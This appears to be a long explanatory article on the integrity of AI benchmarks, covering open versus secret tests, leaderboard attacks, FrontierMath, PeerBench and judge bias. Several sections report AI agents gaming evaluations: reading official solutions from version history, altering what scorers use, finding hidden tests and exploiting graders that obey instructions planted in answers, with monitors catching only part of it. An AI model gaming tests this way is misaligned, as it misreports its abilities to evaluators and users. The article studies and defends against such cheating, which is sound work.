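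Besides access, instructions and the option to ask for help also affected how often models cheated. On a set of simpler problems, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1%. On the SWE-bench tasks with self-contradictory tests, letting GPT-5 stop and ask for human help cut its cheating from 54% to 9%, but this helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

Newer models don't consistently cheat more or less than older ones. Luo and colleagues examined 3,810 successful runs on five agent benchmarks. For SWE-bench Pro, they compared models from the same developer on tasks that all of them had passed, and measured the share of tasks on which each model had cheated in at least one successful attempt. That share rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. For OpenAI's models, it rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to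 zero for GPT-6 Astra. Most of the cheating involved reading the official solution in the project's version history. Access to that history varied between test setups, so the researchers don't attribute the fall to better behaviour.

CAISI found much lower rates in its own past evaluations. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, report successful cheating in 0.1% to 0.3% of logs on two public benchmarks, depending on the type of cheating, and in 4.8% on an internal set of security tasks. These figures are lower bounds and shares of all logs, whereas Luo and colleagues looked only at tasks that models had passed, so the two sets of figures are hard to compare.

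### Eight kinds of weakness

The Berkeley team approached the problem from the other end, by asking how much cheating the benchmarks would allow. On the two of its eight benchmarks where its agent fell short of a full score, it still reached about 98% and 73%, without solving any tasks. A longer paper by the same group, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, covers ten benchmarks. It reports near-perfect scores on nine of them and 219 separate flaws, which fall into eight classes:

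- The agent and the scorer share a computer, so the agent can alter what the scorer uses.
- The agent can reach the reference answers.
- The scorer runs code or commands that the agent supplied.
- A language model that grades the answers obeys instructions hidden in them.
- The scorer looks for matching text and accepts answers that merely contain the right words.
- The scoring rules reward something easier than the task.
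- The scorer trusts information, such as a report of test results, that the agent could have changed.
- The agent has permissions it doesn't need, such as unlimited internet access.

In six of the ten benchmarks, the main weakness was a shared computer, misplaced trust in the agent's output, or both. These flaws are serious because one trick can work on every task. Flaws in scoring rules were also common, but many affected only a single task.

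Keeping their code secret would have given these benchmarks only limited protection. Wang and colleagues' auditing system read the code, so publishing it made the audit easier. But an agent that can open files and run commands can find many of the same weaknesses during a test, and the models Luo and colleagues studied found some. Secrecy would mostly have kept honest outsiders from finding the weaknesses first.

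Fixing the flaws is harder than finding them. One round of fixes stopped almost all of the original exploits, but when Wang and colleagues searched again, only four of the repaired benchmarks had become much harder to cheat. On those four, three rounds of attack and repair brought the share of vulnerable tasks below 10%, and to zero on two of them. The benchmarks that were hard to repair had unsafe designs, such as running the agent and scorer in the same process.

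Luo and colleagues met the same difficulty on a smaller scale. One of their repairs blocked access to a solution through the version history but left a readable copy of the hidden test elsewhere. Repeating the original cheat failed, but fresh agents found the copy in one attempt in seven. Blocking a shortcut can also show how hard a task is without it. Three models had passed a robot-modelling task by finding a description online. After the repair, only one of them passed, in one of its three attempts.

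### What is the key of a benchmark?

Cryptographers settled a similar argument long ago in favour of openness. Kerckhoffs's principle holds that a system should stay secure even when an attacker knows everything about it except the key. Engineers publish encryption methods so that others can attack them, and trust the ones that survive. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that benchmarks should be secure by design, and their repair results support this. Benchmarks that kept the agent well isolated from the scorer could withstand an attacker who knew the code.

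A benchmark's questions and answers, or its hidden tests in coding, make a poor key, though they are the obvious candidate. A cryptographic key is a random number that is easy to replace, and knowing old keys doesn't help anyone guess the next one. Test questions have to be written by experts, and developers can use old questions to train for new ones. Using a benchmark also exposes its questions, because a developer that runs its own model can record them.

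A deeper difference is that cryptographers can define precisely what it means to break a cipher. A scoring program can be perfectly secure and still reward the wrong thing, as the narrow tests in SWE-bench Verified did.

The analogy therefore supports publishing the scoring code while keeping the answers secret, and hybrid designs start from that division. It works best for simple scorers, since a developer gains nothing by reading a program that only checks whether the answer is B. But if a language model grades essays, a developer with a copy can practise against it until its own model produces whatever the grader scores highly. Coding tests fall in between. NIST suggests adding checks that the agent can't see, with different values from the visible ones, to catch code that simply returns the expected outputs. Those values are much closer to a real key, since an evaluator can change them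 easily.

### The rise and end of the Open LLM Leaderboard

Hugging Face ran the largest experiment in open evaluation. Its staff had struggled to compare published scores because developers tuned prompts and settings to favour their own models. They responded with the Open LLM Leaderboard, which gave every model the same questions in the same order so that anyone could reproduce the results. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* reports that the site had more than 2 million visitors in ten months, and that about 300,000 people a month used it and took part in it.

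The leaderboard made scores comparable, but critics doubted that the comparisons were useful. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm, accused the leaderboard of leading the open-source movement to build models that were "useless for real usage", because its tests had little to do with how people use chatbots. A writer who had helped with the project early on accepted part of this criticism in Interconnects' *In defense of the open LLM leaderboard*, but rejected the charge of total uselessness.

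After about a year, the scores had flattened near the top and Hugging Face replaced the tests. The new tests were harder and less open to gaming, according to *Challenging Human-Level Models*, and the ranking changed considerably. Any change of tests would reorder a ranking somewhat, so the new order doesn't prove that the old leaders had gamed the earlier tests.

The second version didn't last either. In March 2025, three weeks before Meta released Llama 4, the Hugging Face user burtenshaw announced that the leaderboard was "completed, retired, dead" and listed alternatives, with Chatbot Arena first. Readers who switched to Chatbot Arena gave up results that anyone could reproduce for rankings that depended on the operator's private decisions, but they gained questions that changed every day, which a fixed public test can't offer.

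### What open weights add

Even when a test is open, it can be unclear which model was tested. Open weights remove much of that doubt, because evaluators can run the model themselves. After the confusion over Llama 4, Arena could add the downloadable version to its leaderboard, as it explained in a notice that Willison (2025) reproduced. Evaluators with their own computers can also repeat the test years later and use secret questions without sending them to anyone.

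Large models need expensive hardware, so many evaluators rent access from companies that run open models for others. Epoch AI tested several models on GPQA-Diamond through different providers and found that every model's score varied by provider. Some providers cut answers short or returned nothing. Others refused requests when they were busy, and Epoch AI counted these refusals as wrong answers in this experiment, though not in its normal evaluations. One provider never received the correct instruction about how long gpt-oss should reason, so the model did equally well at its low, medium and high settings. Newer models, which buyers most want to compare, had more of these problems.

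Evaluators could get a reference score from the developer's own service. But Epoch AI notes that this service often has weaker data security than other providers, so evaluators with private questions may not want to use it. They instead try to reproduce known scores through another provider and hope that it has set the model up correctly.

Open weights do little to help detect contamination. An outsider can prompt an open model to complete a test question from memory, but a similar probe by OpenAI also worked on closed models. A model that fails to recite the answer may still have been trained on it.

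### Publishing the audit trail with the score

Ganhotra's rule is "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would include leakage checks and a second score on a cleaner subset. It would also record how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated details its tests require, and how much uncertainty remains. He wants the same for companies' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported 73.1% on its own coding test and disclosed nothing about the test's contents.

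Logs make the trail much more useful, because outsiders can go back to them when they learn of a new cheat. SWE-bench publishes the logs behind its leaderboard entries. After users discovered that agents could find solutions in the version history, they searched old logs to see how far this had affected the rankings. Wang and colleagues mention that the model IQuest-Coder-V1, whose developer claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench, copied about a quarter of its correct answers from that history.

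Terminal-Bench now requires a log for every successful attempt. An AI agent checks the logs for cheating, and any attempt in which the model cheated scores zero. The organisers promised to publish the checking program so that developers could use it before submitting, and developers can challenge its findings. The rules followed several incidents. One company had stored encrypted solutions inside its agent and later apologised. Another had given its agent the test files, which it said was an accident.

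Luo and colleagues propose reporting an "integrity gap" next to each score, the share of a model's passes that it didn't earn. Suppose model A passes 80 of 100 tasks and an audit finds that 20 of those passes were unearned. It earned 60 passes, and its integrity gap is 25%. If model B passes 70 tasks and 7 were unearned, it earned 63 and its gap is 10%, so B is ahead. A second score on the cleaned subset might not show this, because a model can also cheat on tasks without defects.

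Both numbers depend on how well cheating is detected. In the ImpossibleBench experiments, AI monitors caught 86% to 89% of cheating on the simpler problems but only 42% to 65% on the more realistic ones. People find it difficult too. When two of Luo's co-authors independently labelled 39 logs as earned, unearned or cheating, they disagreed on eight. The automated judges matched their labels on the other 31, but those were presumably the easier cases. Stein, Brown and colleagues point out in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* that some cheating only becomes visible when an auditor compares many logs.

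Published logs can reveal questions and answers, so NIST suggests releasing them only for a representative subset of tasks. Even complete logs rarely expose contamination. GPT-5.2's contamination happened to show in its written reasoning, but a model that reproduces a memorised solution can leave much the same log as one that works the solution out.

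## Secret, random and renewed tests

The main alternative to full openness is a held-out test, whose questions developers can't see until the evaluator has scored their models, and sometimes not even then. The test becomes less secret over time, because developers learn something from every score they receive and every question their models answer. An evaluator can slow this by revealing less in each score, choosing tasks at random, or adding new ones.

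### The Ladder

Machine-learning competitions faced this problem years before chatbots did. Kaggle, a company that hosts such competitions, gives participants the test questions but not the answers. They can submit predictions as often as the rules allow. A public leaderboard shows their scores on one part of the test, and the other part decides the final ranking. A determined participant can learn a lot about the hidden answers from the public scores alone.

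*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that requires no skill at prediction. The attacker submits random yes-or-no answers, keeps the submissions that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them on each question. The vote adds up the small advantage that each kept submission has over chance. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on a test of 12,000 questions, 4,000 of which counted towards the public leaderboard. On a test of that size, 400 random submissions would bring the public score to about 57%, while the score on the other 8,000 would stay at 50%.

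Their solution, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the leaderboard keeps showing the old score. With a margin of one point and a previous best of 70, a submission worth 70.6 still appears as 70, while one worth 72.3 is rounded to 72. All failed attempts therefore look the same to an attacker. A score between 0 and 100 can rise by a full point at most 100 times, so even thousands of submissions reveal little.

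Under Kaggle's method, the error can grow in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of questions behind the public score. Under the Ladder, it grows no faster than the cube root of (log k)/n. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the first figure by ten and raises the second by about a quarter. Hardt (2017) later improved the guarantee with a randomised version of the Ladder in *Climbing a shaky ladder*.

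The Ladder does little harm to honest participants. When Blum and Hardt used it to recalculate the results of a real Kaggle competition with 1,785 valid submissions, the ranking hardly changed. But participants had not overfitted much in that competition, so the evidence that the Ladder stops cheating comes from the simulated attack.

A participant with several accounts can get around the ladder, because each account has its own. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test questions must then grow in proportion to the number of accounts. Private variants on Chatbot Arena created a similar problem, since each one gave its developer another rating.

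The Ladder also protects only against leaks through scores, and a developer that runs its own model sees the questions themselves.

### A game between evaluator and developer

Even if no question leaks, a developer that knows which skills a test covers has a reason to neglect the others. Truong, Wang and colleagues analyse this problem as a game in *Strategic Evaluation*, a paper for the NeurIPS 2026 conference.

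They start with the set F of all tasks that matter to society. A task can be a single question or a whole benchmark. Each task f has a weight μ(f), the probability that someone needs it in real use, and a model's true quality is its average performance under those weights. The evaluator knows only some of the tasks. The developer may know others, for example from its own private tests. The game has three steps:

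1. The evaluator announces how it will choose tasks and calculate the score.
2. The developer chooses a model.
3. The evaluator chooses the tasks and publishes the score.

The developer wants the highest score, while the evaluator wants the highest true quality.

Suppose people use models equally for coding, writing and medical questions, but the published test covers only coding and writing. The developer can build a model that scores 80 on coding and writing and 20 on medicine, or one that scores 75 on all three. The first model gets 80 on the test and the second gets 75, so the developer builds the first. Its true quality, averaged over all three uses, is 60, against 75 for the second. Changing how the evaluator combines the coding and writing scores wouldn't give the developer a reason to improve on medicine.

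Truong and colleagues prove more generally that if a published set of tasks is fixed and leaves something out, then for some possible set of real needs, the developer's best choice is not the best model for society. This is a worst-case result, and many public tests may do much better. Skills often improve together, so a developer that trains its model for coding may also improve it at unlisted tasks.

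Their alternative is the single-sample mechanism. After the developer has chosen its model, the evaluator picks one task at random from a secret collection and scores the model on that task. Because the developer doesn't know what the collection contains, its best strategy is to maximise the model's average performance, weighting each task by how likely it thinks that task is to appear.

If the developer in the example thinks the three subjects are equally likely to be tested, it will now build the model that scores 75 on everything, even if the evaluator has no medical questions. The evaluator can therefore encourage skills it doesn't know how to test, as long as the developer believes the evaluator might test them.

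The result depends on how closely those beliefs, written π̃, match the real needs μ. Truong and colleagues measure the loss as regret, the difference in true quality between the best possible model and the one the developer builds:

regret ≤ 4B · TV(μ, π̃)

B is the largest difference in score between any two models on a single task, so it is at most 1 if scores run from 0 to 1. TV, the total variation distance, is how much probability has to move to turn one set of weights into the other. If real use is 50% coding, 30% writing and 20% medicine, and the developer expects 60%, 30% and 10%, the distance is 0.1 and the bound is 0.4B. Regret is zero if the developer's beliefs are exactly right.

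Regret can't exceed B anyway, so the formula is informative only when the distance is below 0.25. Comparing the two models task by task gives the same bound with a constant of 2 instead of 4.

Truong and colleagues tested the mechanism in a simulation based on the results of 48 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. They fitted eight underlying skills to those results and created a set of 400 tasks. The evaluator knew only 90 of the tasks, which covered four of the skills. However many of those 90 the evaluator published, the result never passed a limit set by the four missing skills. With a random test, a developer that knew all eight skills and had enough tasks of its own to practise on came close to the best possible result. Developers that knew fewer skills did worse.

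### How a random test gives itself away

A score based on one task is too noisy to help a buyer much. If a model gets about half of all tasks right, the standard deviation of a one-task score is 50 points. It falls to 16 points with ten tasks and to 5 with 100. An evaluator therefore wants many tasks, but the developer learns more about the test's contents from each one.

Truong and colleagues calculate how quickly this adds up when the evaluator repeats the test. If it uses k tasks in each of t rounds, then

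regret ≤ 4B · kt/(kt + |F|)

where |F| is the total number of tasks that matter. In this version, the developer begins with correct beliefs about what people need. As it sees more tasks, it pays more attention to what the evaluator tends to ask, including the evaluator's blind spots. The fraction in the formula is the weight the developer puts on what it has seen.

With |F| = 400, the largest possible regret, as a multiple of B, grows as follows:

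| Rounds | Bound with 1 task a round | Bound with 10 tasks a round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 13 | 0.13 | 0.98 |
| 14 | 0.14 | 1.04 |

The bound is informative only while the developer has seen fewer than a third of |F|, or 133 tasks. If the developer sees ten tasks a round, the bound stays informative for 13 rounds, or three months on a weekly leaderboard. At one task a round, it stays informative for about two and a half years. The tighter constant of 2 would extend the ten-task case from three months to about nine.

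When the bound runs out, the theorem no longer guarantees anything, but the developer hasn't necessarily done any harm. In the MMLU-Pro simulation, leakage caused far smaller losses than the bound allows.

The formula could also be too optimistic. It gives the developer's initial beliefs as much weight as 400 observed tasks, so the developer changes its mind slowly. If those beliefs had the weight of only 40 tasks, the bound would stop being informative in the second round of a ten-task test.

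### Finding what the test leaves out

Replacing old questions with new ones of the same kind makes memorisation harder. The benchmark LiveBench changes its tasks every month, and PeerBench, a proposed community-run exam, would also renew its tests. But if the new questions cover the same skills, a developer can still neglect other skills. In the game, the evaluator also has to find out which skills are missing from the test and add them.

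Truong and colleagues suggest that the evaluator could find gaps in the test from reports of failures in real use, or by checking which languages and types of reasoning the test covers. In their model, the evaluator finds one gap in each round and is more likely to find large gaps than small ones. It then devotes a share ρ of the test to tasks near that gap. With ρ = 0.1, the original mismatch between the test and people's needs shrinks by 10% a round and halves in about seven rounds.

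The mismatch doesn't disappear completely, because each correction is imprecise. According to the paper's main text, the remaining error shrinks if corrections are small, but the proof in the appendix gives a limit that doesn't depend on their size. The paper's claim that an evaluator can eventually recover the right incentives therefore holds only approximately.

Renewal also makes the developer's knowledge go out of date, which allows the evaluator to use more tasks. Truong and colleagues derive a formula for the best number per round, where σ is the standard deviation of a model's scores across tasks:

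k* = σρ|F| / (√(ρ|F|) − σ)

With |F| = 400, ρ = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, this gives 20 / (6.32 − 0.5), or about 3.4 tasks a round. The formula minimises the sum of the score's variance and a limit on the loss from leakage. That sum is 0.15 at 3.4 tasks, compared with 0.27 at one task and 0.23 at ten.

A score based on 3.4 tasks has a standard deviation of 27 points, so no buyer could use it to rank models. The formula gives such a small number because it weights a unit of variance the same as a unit of lost quality, whereas an evaluator may well care more about accurate scores. It also omits the factor 4B from the earlier bound, and including it with B = 1 would cut the answer to 1.6 tasks. The formula is more useful for showing what allows a larger test. The best number of tasks grows roughly with the square root of ρ|F|, so an evaluator that corrects its blind spots four times as fast can use about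 twice as many tasks.

Real evaluators tend to be slow to add new tests. HELM, a public collection of benchmarks run by Stanford, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers elsewhere produced hundreds a year. In the simulation, the worst results came from revealing many tasks and rarely correcting the test. Truong and colleagues point out that many benchmarks already work this way.

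### What the developer has to believe

The theory makes strong assumptions about developers. A developer must believe that the evaluator may test skills that it doesn't test, and the developer's guesses about what will be tested must roughly match what people need. Outsiders can't easily measure these beliefs, and Truong and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on them.

A developer that hires the evaluator's former staff could learn that the secret collection contains no medical questions and stop training for them. No test will lead a developer to train for a skill it has never thought of. This matters most for unfamiliar dangers, where the evaluator most wants the developer to look beyond the list.

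The developer in the game also cares only about its average score. A real company may prefer a safe result to a gamble, or focus on a few impressive skills for its next launch. It has customers, who may leave if the model gives bad medical advice. The game leaves out this pressure from customers, so it probably overstates how much a real company would neglect unlisted skills.

### A simulated market for private tests

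Dave and colleagues compared public and private tests in their simulation of the evaluation market. Truong, Wang and Sanmi Koyejo worked on both this simulation and *Strategic Evaluation*, so the two are not fully independent.

The simulation has six developers, 13 benchmarks and 51 groups of customers, and covers 40 months. Each model has a level of ability in each of six areas, such as reasoning, knowledge and safety. Language models play the developers, funders and regulator, while fixed rules govern the customers. The researchers compared each benchmark's published scores with the satisfaction of the customers whose needs it best matched.

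Making all the benchmarks private narrowed the gap between score and satisfaction on ten of them and widened it on three: Instruction Following, Clinical Reasoning and Legal Reasoning. The gap on those three widened in all ten runs with language models. In a version where developers followed simple rules, the gap changed in the same direction as before on 12 of the 13 benchmarks.

The gap widened because a private test in this simulation also measures a slightly different mix of skills from its public version. Suppose a model has abilities of 80 in reasoning and 50 in knowledge. On a clinical test that weights knowledge at 65% and reasoning at 35%, it scores 60.5. If the private version weights the two equally, the model scores 65. Its abilities haven't changed, so its users are no happier, and the gap grows by 4.5 points. On a test that weights reasoning at 65%, the same change would lower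 the score from 69.5 to 65.

In the simulation, models were better at reasoning than at knowledge because the benchmarks overall gave reasoning more weight. The Clinical Reasoning benchmark mainly tests knowledge, and its private version gave more credit for reasoning.

When private tests kept the same weights as public ones, the pattern disappeared. Each benchmark widened in 40% to 70% of runs, about what chance would produce. In the rule-based runs, at least 93% of the change came from rescoring the same abilities under different weights. On 11 of the 13 benchmarks, the researchers detected no effect from developers changing what they built. The result is therefore a useful warning about private tests that measure something different from what their names suggest, but weak evidence for the central claim of *Strategic Evaluation*, that secrecy makes developers build better models.

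Dave and colleagues state that the simulation does not predict any real market. They chose the benchmarks' weights and defined satisfaction with a formula, without checking either against real customers. The split of ten benchmarks to three also depends on these choices. With another domain-expertise benchmark at the start, Clinical and Legal Reasoning never widened in the rule-based runs. When the researchers counted only the customers who cared most about safety, four of the 13 benchmarks changed direction. The simulation can represent evaluators with conflicts of interest, but the evaluator here has no reason to favour anyone.

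### FrontierMath and the keeper of the test

Outsiders can't read a secret test, so they have to trust the organisation that keeps it to make sure that the questions are sound and that no developer has seen them. FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark that OpenAI paid Epoch AI to create, had problems with both the soundness and the secrecy of its questions.

The more than 60 mathematicians who contributed to FrontierMath signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch AI told them not to email the problems or write them up in online editors. The LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* argues that most contributors expected the questions to stay with Epoch AI. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* gives a similar account.

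OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI could see the problems and solutions, except for a planned held-out set. Epoch AI could test any developer's model, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement publicly, which it requested before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but received only ahead of OpenAI's o3 announcement in December. The contract allowed Epoch AI to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, but many of them never heard this.

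OpenAI itself tested o3 on the problems and announced a score of about 25%. Epoch AI's lead mathematician thought the score was genuine but wrote that Epoch couldn't vouch for it yet, because it was still developing the held-out set. A colleague's comment had given the impression that the set already existed.

Epoch AI then planned to give OpenAI the statements of 50 problems but withhold the solutions. Romer objected in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that this ruled out a test on problems nobody at OpenAI had seen in advance. He was right, because a company that can't copy the solutions can still pay mathematicians to solve the problems if it has the statements.

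Later results allow a partial check. By March 2026, OpenAI had access to all 290 private problems in the easier Tiers 1–3, but not to 53 of the solutions. For the research-level Tier 4, it could see 28 problems and their solutions, while Epoch AI kept the other 20 entirely to itself. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* report how two OpenAI models did on each part:

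| Model and problems | OpenAI had the solutions | Epoch AI held them out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |

If OpenAI had trained on the solutions, its models should have done better in the first column. On Tier 4 they did worse, perhaps because the held-out problems were easier. On Tiers 1–3 they did ten points better, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only 53 held-out solutions, an advantage would have to reach about 15 points to be distinguishable from chance, so a smaller one could go undetected.

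The comparison also can't detect a subtler use of the problems. Several people in the LessWrong discussion worried that OpenAI could repeatedly test experimental models on the problems to see which research ideas worked. Rival developers had no such access. If this helped OpenAI build models that were better at this kind of mathematics, those models would also score higher on the held-out problems.

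FrontierMath's secrecy also meant that few people could look for mistakes. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out in June, 19 months after FrontierMath was announced. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the total. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose for every model but the ranking stayed similar. Publishing the questions might not have exposed the errors sooner, since SWE-bench Verified was public for 18 months before OpenAI published its audit. But outsiders can check the problems in SWE-bench Verified, whereas they have to take Epoch AI's corrections largely on trust.

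Epoch AI has since made a stronger promise about access for a separate collection of open problems. It offers paid access to the programs that check solutions and commits, on its *FrontierMath* page, to giving no customer exclusive access.

Epoch AI has also built a test that doesn't depend on secret answers. Its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces 68 problems that were unsolved in August 2026. An AI system must prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget, and the problems are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. No developer could train on the solutions because none existed, and anyone can verify a proof. Similar tests are possible only in fields where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. They also run out, because a problem can't be reused once its solution is public.

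### Public design, private questions

A hybrid benchmark is meant to keep its questions secret while being open enough for outsiders to judge the test. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose that evaluators keep a benchmark's content private and publish its design. The content includes the questions, the answers and the scoring rules. The design covers what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so.

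Their case for private content rests partly on economic theory. In one model from 2018, an employer tells a worker that it will judge performance by one of two sets of weights, without saying which, so the worker has to spread effort over several goals. Hiding the choice of weights can work better than any transparent scheme if the worker dislikes risk and knows more than the employer about the worker's own strengths.

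The SAT, a US college admissions test, is the closest existing example of a hybrid. The College Board keeps current questions confidential but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. Admissions officers can therefore judge whether the test is useful without seeing the questions.

AI evaluators find it harder than examiners to keep questions secret, because a developer can record far more of a test than a student can remember. Scale AI, which runs a set of private leaderboards called SEAL, therefore excludes models that may already have encountered the questions. NIST avoids the problem in its face recognition tests by having companies submit their algorithms, which it tests on images that it often keeps secret even afterwards. Evaluators of language models can usually do the same only with open-weight models.

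NIST also has no product to sell, whereas Scale AI sells training data to AI developers. Truong and colleagues worry that the tasks in that data could resemble those in Scale's SEAL tests, which would give its customers an advantage even if no question leaked. Outsiders can't rule this out from SEAL's published general methods.

Supporters of full openness object that any hidden part of a test can conceal bias and favour developers with special access. They would rather deal with contamination by continually adding new public tests. Supporters of full secrecy consider reproducibility less important than stopping models from memorising answers. Truong and colleagues reply that a hybrid can protect the questions and still earn trust, but concede that none of the five tests they examined fully achieves this.

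A public design has another drawback. In the game-theoretic model in *Strategic Evaluation*, a random test encourages broad skills because the developer doesn't know what the evaluator can test. A detailed specification removes much of that uncertainty. If it lists coding and writing but not medicine, the developer can neglect medicine almost as safely as if the test itself were published. An evaluator could describe its aims broadly and reserve the right to test other things, but outsiders would then find it harder to judge whether the test measures what it should.

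The proposal is also unclear about whether scoring should be secret. It includes the scoring rules in the private content, but according to its conclusion, evaluators should publish their scoring methods. As with open benchmarks, publishing them makes more sense when the scorer is a simple program than when it is a language model that grades essays.

Either choice leaves mistakes in the questions hidden. An evaluator could let independent experts inspect the questions under a confidentiality agreement, or publish each set after retiring it. Publication would let anyone check old scores, but replacing the questions in a test like FrontierMath would be expensive. One participant in the LessWrong discussion estimated that the original set had cost between $400,000 and $2 million.

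## Community-run exams and cryptographic commitments

Many people could each write and guard a small part of a secret test, so that one leak exposes only a few questions, rather than one organisation being trusted with all of it. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes such an exam, called PeerBench, modelled on supervised human exams like the SAT. A prototype is online.

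### A test's path through PeerBench

Contributors write the tests and reviewers check them. Both register with a credential such as a university email address, and in the full design they also deposit money that they lose if they misbehave. A test then goes through five steps:

1. A contributor writes questions and a program that scores the answers, and submits a commitment to both. The commitment is a cryptographic fingerprint that would expose any later change.
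2. A central server schedules the test for every registered model. The contributor sends the models the questions, records their answers and calculates their scores.
3. The server assigns at least three reviewers at random. They see a small random part of the test as images, check it against the commitment, rerun the scoring, and rate the test's quality from −1 to 2. Reviewers with better reputations count for more in the average.
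4. The server gives the test a weight and adds it to a pool of live tests. A model's score is its weighted average over these tests.
5. Whenever a new test joins the pool, the server retires another, starting with any that have zero weight and then taking the oldest. It publishes the retired test in full, with the models' answers and the reviews, and never uses it to score later models.

The weight depends on the reviewers' average rating and the contributor's reputation:

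weight = max{0, 0.7 · quality + 0.3 · min(2, reputation/100)}

The highest possible weight is 2. Suppose a contributor with a reputation of 200 submits a poor test, and reviewers give it an average rating of −0.5. The rating lowers the test's weight by 0.35 and the contributor's reputation raises it by 0.6, so the test still has a weight of 0.25. A newcomer with no reputation would need a rating of about 0.36 to get the same weight. With three equally trusted reviewers, the weight of the experienced contributor's test drops to zero only if all three rate it −1.

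The contributor also loses little by submitting a bad test. Reputation is the sum of the ratings of all their tests, plus bonuses for proven expertise, so this test lowers it from 200 to 199.5. Someone could build that reputation with 400 mediocre tests and then use it to push through tests that favour one developer. Wohnig and colleagues present the formula as an example that is open to change. Giving every test with a negative rating a weight of zero would be a simple repair.

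The temptation for reviewers is to copy earlier ratings. Their reputation depends on how closely their ratings match the consensus, and they can see the reviews already submitted for the same test. A reviewer who copies will probably do well without reading the questions.

### What the server and the developers still control

The PeerBench prototype's central server handles registration, assigns reviewers, updates reputations, stores the records and publishes the leaderboards, so PeerBench is not yet decentralised under the strict definition. Contributors share the writing and reviewing of tests, but a single operator controls the published result. Kaggle divides the work similarly. Google's *Introducing Community Benchmarks on Kaggle* explains how users can write their own tasks and run them on leading models through Kaggle's platform.

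PeerBench's operator would find some abuses harder to hide, because anyone can check a retired test against its cryptographic commitment and recalculate the scores. Outsiders would find it harder to check whether the server chose the reviewers at random.

Developers keep some control too. Wohnig and colleagues want models to take the exam in a sealed computing environment, but in the prototype developers still run their own models, so they can record the questions or run a different model from the one they sell. A contributor could also sell questions to a developer in advance, and the commitment would still match because the test hasn't changed. Wohnig and colleagues expect such deals to show up as suspicious differences between a model's scores on different contributors' tests. That is plausible for a large advantage, but a small one would be hard to tell from an ordinary difference in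 skill. *Benchmarking is Broken* is a position paper and reports no experiments on how well these safeguards work.

### Commit and reveal

A commitment relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. The fingerprint is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse, and changing a single character of the text produces a different one. A judge can use this to seal a score:

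1. The judge decides on a score, say 83, and generates a long random number called a salt.
2. The judge publishes the hash of the score and the salt together, and keeps both secret.
3. After the deadline, the judge publishes the score and the salt.
4. Anyone can hash them again and check that the result matches.

The salt is necessary because scores are easy to guess. If the judge hashed only a whole number from 0 to 100, a rival could hash all 101 possibilities and see which one matched.

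A matching hash proves that the judge fixed the score before the deadline, if the record of when the hash appeared is reliable. Many designs therefore put the hash on a blockchain, a shared record that no single participant can easily rewrite. The method stops judges from copying each other's published votes and contributors from rewriting a question after seeing the answers.

A commitment doesn't prove that the judge was honest, blind or competent. A judge may have taken a bribe, learned the author's name privately or misunderstood the answer, and two judges can agree on a score before either commits. The hash of a bad test is also as valid as the hash of a good one. A cheat can commit to several different scores and later reveal only the most convenient one, so the rules have to limit the number of commitments and penalise anyone who leaves one unopened.

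### Seven judges, with and without names

Sealing scores before revealing which model wrote each answer is useful only if knowing the author would influence the judges. Pardasani and Singh tested this in a pilot reported in *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (August 2026). Three language models answered 58 questions, half of them factual and half about politics or preferences. Seven models, including those three, scored the same stored answers twice, once without the author's name and once with it. No model judged its own answers, which left 18 pairs of judge and author.

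The most striking results came from questions about the international rivalry over computer chips, a subset of the 17 political questions. The judge GLM 5.1 rated Sarvam M higher by 7 points when shown its name (p = 0.025), and Qwen3 32B rated it higher by 5.2 (p = 0.043). But over all 29 subjective questions, GLM's difference was only 2.7 points and not statistically significant, and Qwen's was slightly negative.

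The pilot made so many comparisons that some were likely to look significant by chance. Its two main tables, one for factual and one for subjective questions, each cover 18 pairs. Three of these 36 comparisons have a p-value below 0.05. If names made no difference and the comparisons were independent, chance would produce about two such results on average, and three or more roughly a quarter of the time. None of the comparisons passes a standard correction for 36 tests, which requires a p-value below about 0.0014, since the lowest in the tables is 0.0042. Some comparisons also rest on very few answers. For example, Llama 3.3 70B's factual scores cover only six to eight questions per author.

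There is also a mistake in the paper's definition of the gap. Under its formula, a positive number means that a judge gave a lower score when it knew the name, but in the text a positive number means a higher score. The figures above follow the text.

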